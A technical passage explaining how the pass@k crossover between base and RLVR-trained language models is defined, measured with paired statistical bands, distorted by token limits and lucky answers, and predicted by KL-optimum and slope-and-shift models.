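# How the pass@k crossover between base and RL-trained language models moves with training length, KL penalty and model size

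## What the crossover is and what it means for it to move

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with unit tests. The base model is the model that training starts from, which may already have been fine-tuned after pretraining. The RL-trained model usually solves more problems than its base model when each gets one attempt per problem. But the base model often catches up and goes ahead when each gets tens or hundreds of attempts and only one has to succeed. The crossover is the number of attempts at which this happens.

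Researchers disagree about what the crossover shows about RLVR. The answer depends partly on whether the base model needs more or fewer attempts to catch up with the RL-trained model when training is longer, when the penalty for departing from the base model is stronger, and when the base model is larger.

### How the training works

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The language model samples an answer, the program compares the final result with the known one or runs the tests, and the answer earns a reward only if it passes. An update then makes the rewarded answers more probable. Training includes no worked solutions, so the positive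 examples the model learns from are all answers it produced itself.

Many RLVR runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of G answers from the current model and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines whether the update raises or lowers that answer's probability, and how strongly. For example, if G = 8 and two answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

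If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. This happens 92% of the time for a problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts. The problem then provides no reward signal, although updates on other problems can still change how the model handles it. These rarely solved problems have little effect on a single-attempt score but a large effect when the model gets hundreds of attempts.

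Some runs add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over answers sampled from the model in training, of the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under that model divided by its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the base model. With the penalty, training maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(model in training ‖ reference model).

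At λ = 0 there is no KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a larger λ increases the penalty for moving the same distance. *DeepSeekMath* put the KL penalty directly into the GRPO loss with a coefficient of 0.04. Some later recipes leave it out.

### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to measure Codex, an early code-writing model. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

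Drawing exactly k answers per problem and checking whether any of them passes gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 answers right and the evaluator wants pass@3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three of the ten answers, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them pick only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The average of such values over all problems is the benchmark's pass@3.

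Chen and colleagues show that computing pass@k directly from the observed success rate p, as 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives an estimate that is too low on average. For a success rate of 0.2 and k = 3, this formula gives 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. The gap between it and the unbiased formula grows as k approaches n. With one correct answer in ten and k = 10, the unbiased formula gives 1 and the direct calculation gives 0.65. This bias matters for the crossover because the base model overtakes the RL-trained model at large k.

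*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a second proof that the formula is unbiased, by averaging over all subsets of size k, and notes that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k. An evaluation with 128 answers per problem can therefore give unbiased estimates only up to k = 128. At k = 128, the formula gives 1 for any problem with at least one correct answer and 0 for the rest, so the pass@k curve ends at the fraction of problems the model solved at least once.

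### The difference curve and k*

Write p for the chance that the base model solves a given problem in one attempt, and q for the RL-trained model's chance on the same problem. The base model's pass@k is then the average over problems of 1 − (1−p)^k, and the trained model's is the average of 1 − (1−q)^k. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, studies the difference between the two on the same problems:

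D(k) = pass@k of the RL-trained model − pass@k of the base model.

D(k) can change sign on a benchmark of only two problems. Suppose the base model solves one in 30% of attempts and the other in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%. Over 256 attempts, both models are almost certain to solve the easier problem, but the chance of solving the harder one falls from 92% to 2.5%, so pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. The gain on the easier problem dominates the average at k = 1 but makes no practical difference at k = 256, where the gap between the models comes from the harder problem.

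The crossover, k*, is the smallest k at which D(k) turns negative after being positive. It moves outward when k* grows, meaning that the base model needs more samples to catch up, and inward when k* shrinks. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses "crossover" more broadly, for any sign change in D(k), and two curves can in principle have several. The published plots usually show a single change, from positive to negative.

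### Where the dispute came from

This pattern was reported before the term RLVR existed. *DeepSeekMath* compared its RL-trained model with the instruction-tuned model it started from, on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over K answers but did not raise pass@K. The paper's explanation was that training had moved correct answers that the model could already produce to the top of its output distribution, without improving its "fundamental capabilities". The run was not RLVR in the strict sense, because a learned reward model scored the answers.

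In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues centred an argument on this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared publicly released RLVR models with the purely pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models they were built on, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem from each model. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up with and overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual reasoning tasks, where the RL runs started from instruction-tuned models.

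Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions the base model can already reach, but narrows the set of problems it can solve at all. Because a base model with hundreds of attempts at a short numerical answer will sometimes guess it, they read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. The base model solved 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one answer rested on sound reasoning. The same was true of 5 of 6 problems on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, excluding one ambiguous case. Guessing therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the base model's gains, though the AIME check covers very few problems. Success on programming tasks, where an answer must pass every unit test, is even harder to attribute to luck.

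*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reached a different result a month later. Its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stayed ahead of their base models at every reported k from 8 to 64, on both programming problems and AIME. Those base models had already learned from the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Because the two papers used different starting models and training recipes, neither result refutes the other. Yue and colleagues kept their conclusion in their NeurIPS slides but limited it to current RLVR in the open-source community.

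### How to tell which way the crossover has moved

Suppose an evaluator has pass@k curves for a base model and for two checkpoints (saved states of the model) from one RLVR run. The base model does not change during the run, so only the trained model's curve moves, as long as the evaluator keeps the same problems, sampling temperature and token limit per answer.

Suppose also that each checkpoint starts above the base model at k = 1 and crosses its curve once. The direction in which the crossover moves then depends only on the two checkpoints' pass@k at the old k*, where the earlier checkpoint and the base model are equal. If the later checkpoint's pass@k there is lower than the earlier one's, the later checkpoint is below the base model and crossed at a smaller k, so the crossover has moved inward. If its pass@k is higher, the later checkpoint is still above the base model and crosses at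 a larger k, if at all, so the crossover has moved outward.

Training often raises pass@1 and lowers pass@256. When it does, the later checkpoint's curve starts above the earlier one's and crosses below it at some k in between, called the pivot. The later checkpoint is therefore better than the earlier one at k below the pivot and worse at k above it. As a result, the crossover with the base model moves inward if the pivot is below the old k* and outward if the pivot is above it.

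An invented example shows how much this leaves undetermined. The table gives pass@k in per cent for a base model, an earlier checkpoint and three alternative later checkpoints, A, B and C.

| k | Base model | Earlier checkpoint | Later: A | Later: B | Later: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 40 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 53 | 56 |
| 16 | 57 | 60 | 57 | 61 | 64 |
| 32 | 64 | 64 | 61 | 64 | 67 |
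| 64 | 70 | 68 | 65 | 67 | 70 |
| 128 | 75 | 72 | 69 | 70 | 72 |
| 256 | 79 | 75 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Level with the base model at k = | | 32 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Pivot (level with the earlier checkpoint) at k = | | | 4 | 32 | 128 |

The earlier checkpoint matches the base model at k = 32. (Strictly, k* is 33, the first whole number at which D(k) is below zero.) From the earlier checkpoint to each of the three later ones, pass@1 rises from 40 to 46 and pass@256 falls from 75 to 73. For A, the pivot is at k = 4, pass@32 falls from 64 to 61, and the crossover moves inward to 16. For B, the pivot is at the old crossover, so the crossover stays at 32. For C, the pivot is at 128, pass@32 rises to 67, and the crossover moves outward to 64.

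A fall in pass@256 is therefore not enough to show that the crossover has moved inward, even when pass@1 rises. The direction depends on pass@k near the old k*, which papers do not always report. Yue and colleagues, for instance, tabulate successive training steps only at k = 1 and k = 256. The crossover can also move without the curve rotating. It moves outward if a later checkpoint is better at every k, and inward if it is worse at every k.

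The same reasoning applies to two separate runs from one base model, such as one with a KL penalty and one without, because they share a base curve. It doesn't apply to base models of different sizes, because both curves change. In that case, k* can shift because the larger base model is better at large k, because RLVR affected it differently, or both.

### Location, gain and loss

k* doesn't measure how far apart the curves are on either side of it. In the invented table, all three later checkpoints gain 24 points over the base model at k = 1 and lose 6 points at k = 256, yet their crossovers differ by a factor of four. A bigger loss at large k doesn't reliably mean an earlier crossover, nor does a bigger gain at k = 1 reliably mean a later one.

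Measured curves also show that two models can have quite different gains at k = 1 but similar estimated crossovers. Yang compared two RLVR models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B, with the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter base model that they share, on 1,060 competition problems. At k = 1, ProRL gained 11.4 points over the base and DeepScaleR gained 7.6. At k = 128, they lost nearly the same amount, 2.1 and 2.0 points respectively. Their estimated crossovers were also close, at k = 25 and k = 22, though both estimates have wide confidence intervals.

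The size of the loss also depends on the largest k measured. In the table, the earlier checkpoint trails the base model by 2 points at k = 64 and by 4 points at k = 256, though its crossover is k = 32 in either case.

### Crossovers beyond the largest measured k

Sometimes the trained model is still ahead at the largest k in the evaluation. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If the curves cross at all, k* is larger than the largest measured k, but its value is unknown. Yang therefore gives crossover intervals with no upper end when the data show no clear loss for the trained model.

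For example, in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the RL-trained model led the fine-tuned model it started from by 8.3 points at k = 8 on AIME 2025, but by only 1.2 points at k = 128. The paper attributes the shrinking lead to AIME's narrow range of possible answers. The two curves might cross at k = 200 or k = 2,000, or they might converge without ever crossing. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems, the same model still led by 5 points at k = 128. A summary would report both results as "no crossover up to 128", although only the AIME curves look close to crossing.

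The direction in which a crossover moved can sometimes be determined even when the crossover is censored. If an earlier checkpoint crosses the base curve at k = 60 and a later one is still ahead at k = 256, the crossover has moved outward by an unknown amount. If the earlier checkpoint is still ahead at 256 and the later one falls behind at 180, the crossover has moved inward, and the sign of D(256) is enough to show this. If both checkpoints are still ahead at the largest measured k, the direction is unknown. This is true even if the later checkpoint has a smaller lead there, because the gap between the two checkpoints' curves may change at larger k before either meets the base curve.

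## How precisely a crossover can be located

Showing that the crossover k* has moved requires measuring it accurately, which is difficult. Near the crossover, the two models' pass@k curves rise at almost the same rate, so their difference D(k) crosses zero at a shallow slope, and a small error in D(k) produces a large error in k*.

### How half a percentage point moves k*

Yang's comparison of DeepScaleR-1.5B with its distilled base model on 1,060 competition problems gives an example. With 128 answers per problem and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer, D(k) had these values around the crossing, in percentage points:

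| k | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(k) | +1.45 | +0.77 | +0.38 | −0.11 | −0.45 | −0.94 | −1.30 |

The estimated D(k) turns negative at k = 22. Shifting the whole curve up by half a point would move the crossover to about k = 34, and shifting it down by half a point would move it to about k = 15. Half-point errors are common even with more than a thousand problems, since the standard error of D(k) in this range is roughly 0.4 points.

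An error in D(k) moves the estimated crossover further when the curve is flatter. Between k = 16 and k = 32, D(k) falls by 0.83 points, so an error of half a point moves the estimate by about 0.6 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If D(k) fell by only 0.2 points per doubling, the same error would move it by 2.5 doublings, from 22 to either 4 or 124. One of Yang's own GRPO runs has such a flat curve. It fell behind its base model at k = 214 and trailed by only 0.33 points at k = 4,096, where an error of half a point could put it ahead.

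### Why separate error bars are not enough

Many pass@k plots have no error bars, and the rest usually have a separate one at each k. Separate bars can't establish a crossover, because they don't test the joint claim that the trained model is ahead at one k and behind at a larger k.

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at a single k chosen in advance. A researcher who scans 128 values of k and picks the most negative estimate has more than a 5% chance of being misled. The increase depends on how strongly the errors at different k are correlated. The estimates at k = 40 and k = 41 reuse the same answers, so their errors are nearly identical, while the errors at k = 1 and k = 128 are less similar.

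The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among all values of k and ignores this overlap, so it is too strict. In simulations based on ProRL-1.5B at a 16k-token limit, Yang found that a test with this correction detected the trained model's loss at large k 11% of the time, compared with 22% for a test that accounts for the overlap.

### The paired method

Yang's method works on the differences between the two models, problem by problem:

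1. For each problem, compute the unbiased pass@k of both models and subtract the base model's from the trained model's. The average of these differences over all m problems is the estimate of D(k), and their spread gives its standard error.
2. Draw one random number for each problem from a standard normal distribution. At every k, multiply the problem's deviation from the average difference by that number, then add up the results over all problems and divide by m. This gives a simulated error curve. Because each problem keeps the same random number at all k, the simulated errors at neighbouring k rise and fall together, as the real ones do.
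3. Divide the simulated error at each k by the standard error there, and record the largest absolute value over all k. Repeat this 4,000 times and find the value c that 95% of these maxima stay below.
4. Draw a band from c standard errors below the estimate to c standard errors above it, at every k.

The band should contain the entire true curve in about 95% of evaluations. In Yang's simulations, it did so 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. For DeepScaleR, c was about 2.55, compared with 1.96 for an interval at a single k, so covering the whole curve made the band about 30% wider.

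A crossover counts as supported if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k. The first condition is needed because a model that is worse than its base at every k also shows a loss at large k but has no crossover.

The band also gives an interval for the first k at which the trained model is behind. The interval starts at the first k where the band is no longer entirely above zero and ends at the first k where it is entirely below zero. If the band never falls entirely below zero, the interval has no upper end. For the DeepScaleR data above, the estimate is 22 and the interval runs from 11 to 61, a more than fivefold range.

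Many visible crossings fail this test. Yang applied it to nine public RLVR models at limits of 3k to 16k tokens. Six crossed their base model's curve in the point estimates, but only one, a 7-billion-parameter model from the SimpleRL-Zoo family, passed, and it failed after adjustment for the number of models tested.

The band accounts for the choice of problems and the randomness of the sampled answers, but not for differences between training runs. A second run with the same recipe and another random seed could produce a checkpoint with a different k*. If a study compares one run with a KL penalty to one without, the difference in k* may therefore come from the seed rather than the penalty.

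The same method could also test directly whether the crossover moved between two checkpoints that share a base model and each cross its curve once. An evaluator could put a band around the later checkpoint's pass@k minus the earlier one's. A band entirely above zero at every k where the earlier crossover might lie would show that the crossover moved to a larger k, and a band entirely below zero there would show that it moved to a smaller k. This test is more sensitive than checking whether two wide intervals for k* overlap.

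### Token limits

Statistical error isn't the only difficulty. The measured crossover also depends on the token limit, because an answer that hits the limit before reaching a final result counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its distilled base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | DeepScaleR answers cut off | D(1), points | Estimated crossover | Interval for the first loss |
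|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | none up to k = 64 | 28 or more |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | k = 27, unsupported | 14 or more |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | k = 15, supported | 9 to 33 |

The model weights are the same in all three rows. With an 8k-token limit, the base model fails to finish almost a third of its answers, which lowers its whole pass@k curve and hides the crossover. Raising the limit helps the base model more than DeepScaleR, so the crossover appears and then moves to a smaller k. More than half of DeepScaleR's apparent advantage at k = 1 disappears between 8k and 16k.

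The exact crossover positions are uncertain. The three intervals overlap, and the 16k evaluation drew 256 answers per problem while the others drew 64. On 500 fresh problems at 16k, Yang found no crossover up to k = 64. Half of the 1,000 problems also came from DeepScaleR's training data, and at 32k neither half alone was large enough to support a crossover.

A tight token limit can also put the trained model at a disadvantage. On programming problems with a limit of 2k tokens, the base model hit the limit on 50% of its answers, while the trained models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, hit it on 61% to 82%. Both trained models scored below the base at every k up to 64. With 8k tokens, both had a higher pass@1 than the base, and neither showed a supported crossover.

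Even with a 32k limit, unfinished answers can leave the location of a crossover much less certain than its existence. In the evaluation on 1,060 competition problems, the base model failed to finish 7.8% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for DeepScaleR. Yang recalculated the results assuming that some share of the base model's failed, unfinished answers would have been correct. The crossover remained supported until that share exceeded 83%, but a share of only 25% shrank the interval for the first loss to k = 3 to 4. The calculation gives every unfinished answer the same chance of success, which is probably too generous on the hardest problems.

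A fixed limit on answer length can distort measurements of k* over a training run, because the length of a model's answers can change during training. If answers get shorter, fewer of them hit the limit, so later checkpoints score better at every k and the crossover appears to move outward. It appears to move inward if answers grow towards the limit. Either shift can appear even when the model can solve the same problems as before.

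With a limit of 8k tokens, DeepScaleR failed to finish 12.2% of its answers and ProRL 2.0%, although both were trained from the same base model. A trend in the crossover k* is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report the share of unfinished answers at each checkpoint and check that a higher limit gives the same trend.

### How many problems and how many answers

An evaluator with a fixed budget can add problems or draw more answers to each one. The variance of the estimated D(k) shows which helps more:

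variance = (variation between problems + sampling noise within problems) / m.

The first term reflects real differences in how much training improved or worsened performance on each problem. Drawing more answers per problem reduces only the second term, while adding problems reduces the contribution of both.

Yang compared two designs for DeepScaleR at 16k tokens, each with 512,000 answers in total, using simulations from a model fitted to the measured data. A test at the 1% significance level detected the loss 88% of the time with 4,000 problems and 128 answers per problem, and 49% of the time with 1,000 problems and 512 answers per problem.

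The number of problems needed to detect a loss rises steeply as the loss gets smaller. The next table shows the chance of detecting a loss at the 5% significance level with about 1,000 problems, and the smallest design Yang simulated that raises this chance to at least 80%.

| Model and token limit | Loss at the largest k, points | Chance of detection | Design for at least 80% (problems × answers) |
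|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 32k | 1.9 at k = 128 | 81% | 1,060 × 128 |
| DeepScaleR, 16k | 1.1 at k = 256 | 63% | 4,000 × 128 |
| ProRL, 16k | 0.9 at k = 256 | 21% | 8,000 × 256 |
| A GRPO run of 100 updates, 3k | 0.4 at k = 256 | 7% | 32,000 × 256 |

In the last two cases, failing to find a significant crossover would be very weak evidence that there is no crossover, because that is the most likely result even if one exists.

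Crossovers are much harder to locate precisely on small benchmarks. When k equals the number of answers drawn, each problem counts as either solved or unsolved, so D(k) can change only in steps of 1/m. An AIME competition year has 30 problems, so each step is 3.3 points, which is larger than any of the losses in the table. A single problem can therefore shift k* between two checkpoints compared on AIME alone.

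### Why the curve cannot be extended far beyond the data

Testing more problems can't make up for drawing fewer than k answers per problem. Singh and Singh (2026) prove this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* for problems drawn at random from a larger population. The failure rate at k is the average over problems of (1 − p)^k, where p is a problem's success rate. At k = 2 this is the average of 1 − 2p + p², and at larger k it depends on the averages of all powers of p up to p^k. But n answers per problem determine these averages only up to p^n. Adding problems makes the estimates of those averages more precise but doesn't determine the averages of higher powers.

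Two sets of problems can therefore produce exactly the same distribution of success counts at n = 64 and still have different failure rates at larger k, and testing more problems with 64 answers each would not distinguish them. In one of Singh and Singh's constructions, the first set has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its failure rate is 1/(k + 1). The second has only a limited number of distinct success rates, and its failure rate eventually falls exponentially.

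The resulting uncertainty varies a lot. Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 answers per problem to test what an evaluator with only 16 could conclude about k = 1,000. The highest failure rate compatible with the data was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 answers per problem, the range on the two MATH evaluations shrank to about 3%.

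Researchers can get a single forecast by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fitting a Beta distribution and using it to compute pass@k for k beyond the data. Singh and Singh point out that the result depends on the assumed shape, though they don't reject such forecasts. On one set of GSM8K problems, with one method of smoothing the observed success rates, a Beta-based forecast underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85.

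Yang tested whether extrapolation could predict the crossover itself. Yang trained four models with GRPO and one by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, all starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model pretrained for mathematics. Yang fitted a flexible statistical model to 256 answers for each of 3,000 problems and recorded its predictions before sampling the harder problems up to k = 4,096.

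Close to k = 256, the predictions were fairly good. They placed the four GRPO crossovers between k = 196 and k = 321, and the measured crossovers were between 178 and 234. At k = 4,096, the predictions had the wrong sign for two of the five models. One GRPO model was predicted to lead its base by 1.2 points but trailed by 0.3. The fine-tuned model was predicted to fall behind at k = 2,875 but was still 0.8 points ahead at 4,096. The 90% prediction intervals contained the measured values, but they were about 6 points wide, roughly ten times the size of the effects.

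A sample of 256 answers per problem is too small to distinguish between very low success rates. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts and one that it solves once in 100,000 will both usually show no successes in 256. Over 4,096 attempts, the model has a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second. If a trained model is still ahead at the largest sampled k, the evaluator has to draw more answers, because a fitted curve can't reliably locate the crossover k*.

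### Lucky answers and CoT-Pass@K

The location of the crossover also depends on what counts as solving a problem. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and with enough attempts this becomes likely on some benchmarks. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would be right at least once with a probability of 12% in 128 attempts and 64% in 1,024. If the base model guesses more often than the trained one, lucky answers raise its pass@k at large k and move the crossover to a smaller k. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) provides some direct evidence of lucky answers. It flags suspicious solutions on AIME 2025 and concludes that they can inflate pass@k considerably.

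Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. An attempt succeeds only if the final answer is correct and a second language model approves the reasoning.

Under ordinary pass@k, the purely pretrained Qwen2.5-32B caught up with or overtook DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model built on it. The trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to k = 1,024, so any crossover there would lie beyond the measured range. Its lead was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, two other mathematics benchmarks, and absent on Minerva.

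*CRoS* (2026) reports a similar shift for a model that was also rewarded in training when its answers depended causally on its written reasoning. On five datasets, this model led its base on ordinary pass@k up to k = 64 and fell behind at k = 128. It still led at k = 128 under the stricter CoT-Pass@K, where the base model scored 50.5%, compared with 89.5% on ordinary pass@k.

These results depend on whether the judge checks the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this by inserting errors into 720 correct solutions. In one test, they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer intact. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges accepted 93% and 98% of the originals, and the same shares of the altered ones. The larger judges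 accepted far fewer solutions when the final answer was wrong, which suggests they relied mainly on the answer.

Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@K fell from 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models to 4.1 for a newer generation. In one test, raising the token limit changed pass@64 by more than 50 points, while the two measures remained equal. For newer models, the token limit may therefore affect the measured crossover far more than the choice between these two measures.

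The audit doesn't fully overturn the result of Wen and colleagues. Their base model belongs to the older generation, where the two measures differ, and they checked some of the rejected solutions by hand. A lucky guess may also contain much cruder mistakes than one altered number. But a judge that misses small errors can approve flawed solutions, so a crossover under CoT-Pass@K doesn't reliably show where the base model catches up in valid reasoning.

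Guessing also can't explain every crossover under ordinary pass@k, as the solutions that Yue and colleagues read already suggested. Yang's 1,060 competition problems include no multiple-choice questions, and the estimated crossovers on them are at k = 22 and k = 25. With that many attempts, uniform guessing would find an AIME-style answer only about 2% of the time.

Lucky answers could still distort a trend during training. If a model guesses less as training continues, its pass@k at large k can fall and the crossover can move to a smaller k, even if the model has lost no valid solutions.

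## What theory predicts about the direction of movement

Mathematical models of training can show what would move the crossover k* without the sampling error found in measurements. The simplest model predicts no crossover. Models that predict one add some imperfection of real training, and the direction in which k* moves depends on which imperfection they add.

### The exact optimum has no crossover

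Suppose that training with a KL penalty found the best possible model for each problem separately, with the base model as the reference. As before, p is the base model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt and q is the trained model's. The expected reward is simply q. For a given q, the KL divergence is smallest when the correct answers keep their base-model proportions among themselves and the wrong answers keep theirs. The objective for one problem then depends only on p and q:

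q − λ × [q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p))].

Its derivative with respect to q is 1 − λ × [log(q/(1−q)) − log(p/(1−p))]. Setting this to zero gives

log(q/(1−q)) = log(p/(1−p)) + 1/λ.

The log-odds of success, log(p/(1−p)), are 0 at a success rate of 50% and negative below it. The optimum adds 1/λ to the log-odds of every problem. If λ = 0.2, for example, the log-odds rise by 5, which raises a base-model success rate of 1% to 60%.

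The success rate therefore rises on every problem where the base rate is between 0 and 1, and stays at 0 where the base rate is 0. The trained model's pass@k is never below the base model's for any k, so the curves don't cross. λ affects the size of each increase but never causes a decrease.

The same holds when training rewards pass@k instead of single attempts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) derives the optimum for that objective. The shift becomes k(1−q)^(k−1)/λ, which is larger for hard problems than for easy ones but positive for all of them.

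GRPO changes the size of the shift because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses an idealised GRPO that finds the exact optimum at every iteration. If s is the success rate after the previous iteration, the next one has log-odds of log(p/(1−p)) plus

1 / (λ × √(s(1−s) + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The square root is about 0.5 at most, so the shift is at least about 2/λ, and it is larger for very hard problems. Mroueh proves that the success rate settles above that of the reference model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) restates this guarantee for every step of training, provided that the checker makes no mistakes.

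Real runs stop far short of this optimum. At λ = 0.001, the formula for the ordinary objective gives a shift of 1,000, enough to raise almost any non-zero success rate to nearly 100%. Yang trained GRPO models with that coefficient for 100 updates, and they still fell behind their base model at around k = 200. For ProRL-1.5B, Yang estimated a shift of only 2.56 at a 16k-token limit.

The observed crossovers must therefore arise because training falls short of the optimum. A real run samples a few answers per problem, stops after a limited number of updates, and uses one set of parameters for all problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves that sharing parameters matters, because if each problem had its own model and training followed the exact gradient, no problem's success rate would ever fall and no crossover could form.

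### The slope-and-shift model

Training can also sharpen the base model's output, which means that it makes likely answers even more likely whether or not they are correct. Yang represents this with a simple model that changes the log-odds in two ways:

log(q/(1−q)) = β × log(p/(1−p)) + γ.

The shift γ raises every problem's log-odds by the same amount, while the slope β multiplies the original log-odds. If β is above 1, the slope lowers the log-odds of problems that started below a 50% success rate, and lowers the hardest ones most. The exact KL optimum has β = 1 and γ = 1/λ.

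When β is above 1, the two effects cancel at the break-even difficulty

p* = σ(−γ/(β−1)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Problems with a base success rate above p* improve and those below it get worse. This produces the usual crossover.

Yang also derives an approximate formula for where the crossover falls. It assumes that base success rates follow a Beta distribution and that p* is small:

log k* ≈ γ/(β−1) + [β/(a(β−1))] × log[βΓ(a)/Γ(a/β)].

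Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and a is smaller when the benchmark contains more very hard problems. The next table applies the formula with a = 0.5. It also shows what happens to two problems, one that the base model solves in 20% of attempts and one that it solves in 0.1%.

| Slope β | Shift γ | The 20% problem becomes | The 0.1% problem becomes | Break-even p* | k* |
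|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 72% | 0.064% | 0.25% | about 385 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 87% | 0.17% | 0.034% | about 2,850 |
| 2 | 5 | 90% | 0.015% | 0.67% | about 136 |
| 2 | 6 | 96% | 0.040% | 0.25% | about 369 |

Suppose the first row is an early checkpoint and the others are possible later ones. If only the shift grows, from 3 to 4, the 0.1% problem gains instead of losing, and the crossover moves to a k more than seven times as large. If the slope also rises to 2 and the shift reaches 5, the crossover falls to k = 136, even though the easier problem does better than in either of the first two rows. With a slope of 2, the shift has to reach 6 to keep the crossover roughly where it was.

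The direction in which the crossover moves depends mainly on the ratio γ/(β−1), where γ is the shift and β is the slope. The crossover moves outward if γ grows proportionally faster than β−1, and inward if it grows proportionally more slowly. More training can move it either way, and pass@1 can rise in both cases.

The distribution of difficulty matters less in these examples. With β = 1.5 and γ = 3, lowering a from 1 to 0.25 moves k* from about 548 to about 305. Two benchmarks can still give different crossovers for the same model, even when training has the same effect at each difficulty level.

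### Problems of equal difficulty do not change alike

Under the slope-and-shift model, two problems with the same base success rate p should have the same success rate q after training, because q depends only on p. Yang tested this prediction and rejected the model, along with every other model that uses a single response curve.

Two problems from AIME 2024 show the failure. ProRL's base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Sampling chance doesn't explain the difference. When Yang split ProRL's 128 answers to the first problem into two halves, 53 were correct in one half and 52 in the other.

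These two problems are extreme, but 38% of the full set of 1,060 competition problems fell outside the range that would contain 95% of them if they all followed a single curve and differed only by sampling noise. Yang found the same kind of spread in all 20 comparisons tested, including those using programming problems or base models from outside the Qwen family.

A single curve could turn small differences in p that the measurements missed into large differences in q, but only if it were steep enough. Yang calculated that for ProRL, q would have to rise at least 5.9 times as fast as p somewhere on the curve, which is more than twice the steepest slope of the fitted curve. The required slope also grew as Yang used more base-model answers to measure p, whereas it would level off if a single curve were the cause.

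Sharpening itself can make equally hard problems diverge. Take two invented problems that a base model solves in 10% of attempts, each with one correct answer. On the first, the remaining 90% all goes to the same wrong answer. On the second, it is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers with 1% each. Now sharpen the model by squaring every probability and rescaling so that they add up to 1:

- On the first problem, the correct answer has a weight of 0.01 against 0.81 for the wrong one, so the success rate falls from 10% to 1.2%.
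- On the second, the correct answer has a weight of 0.01 against 0.009 for all the wrong ones together, so the success rate rises to 53%.

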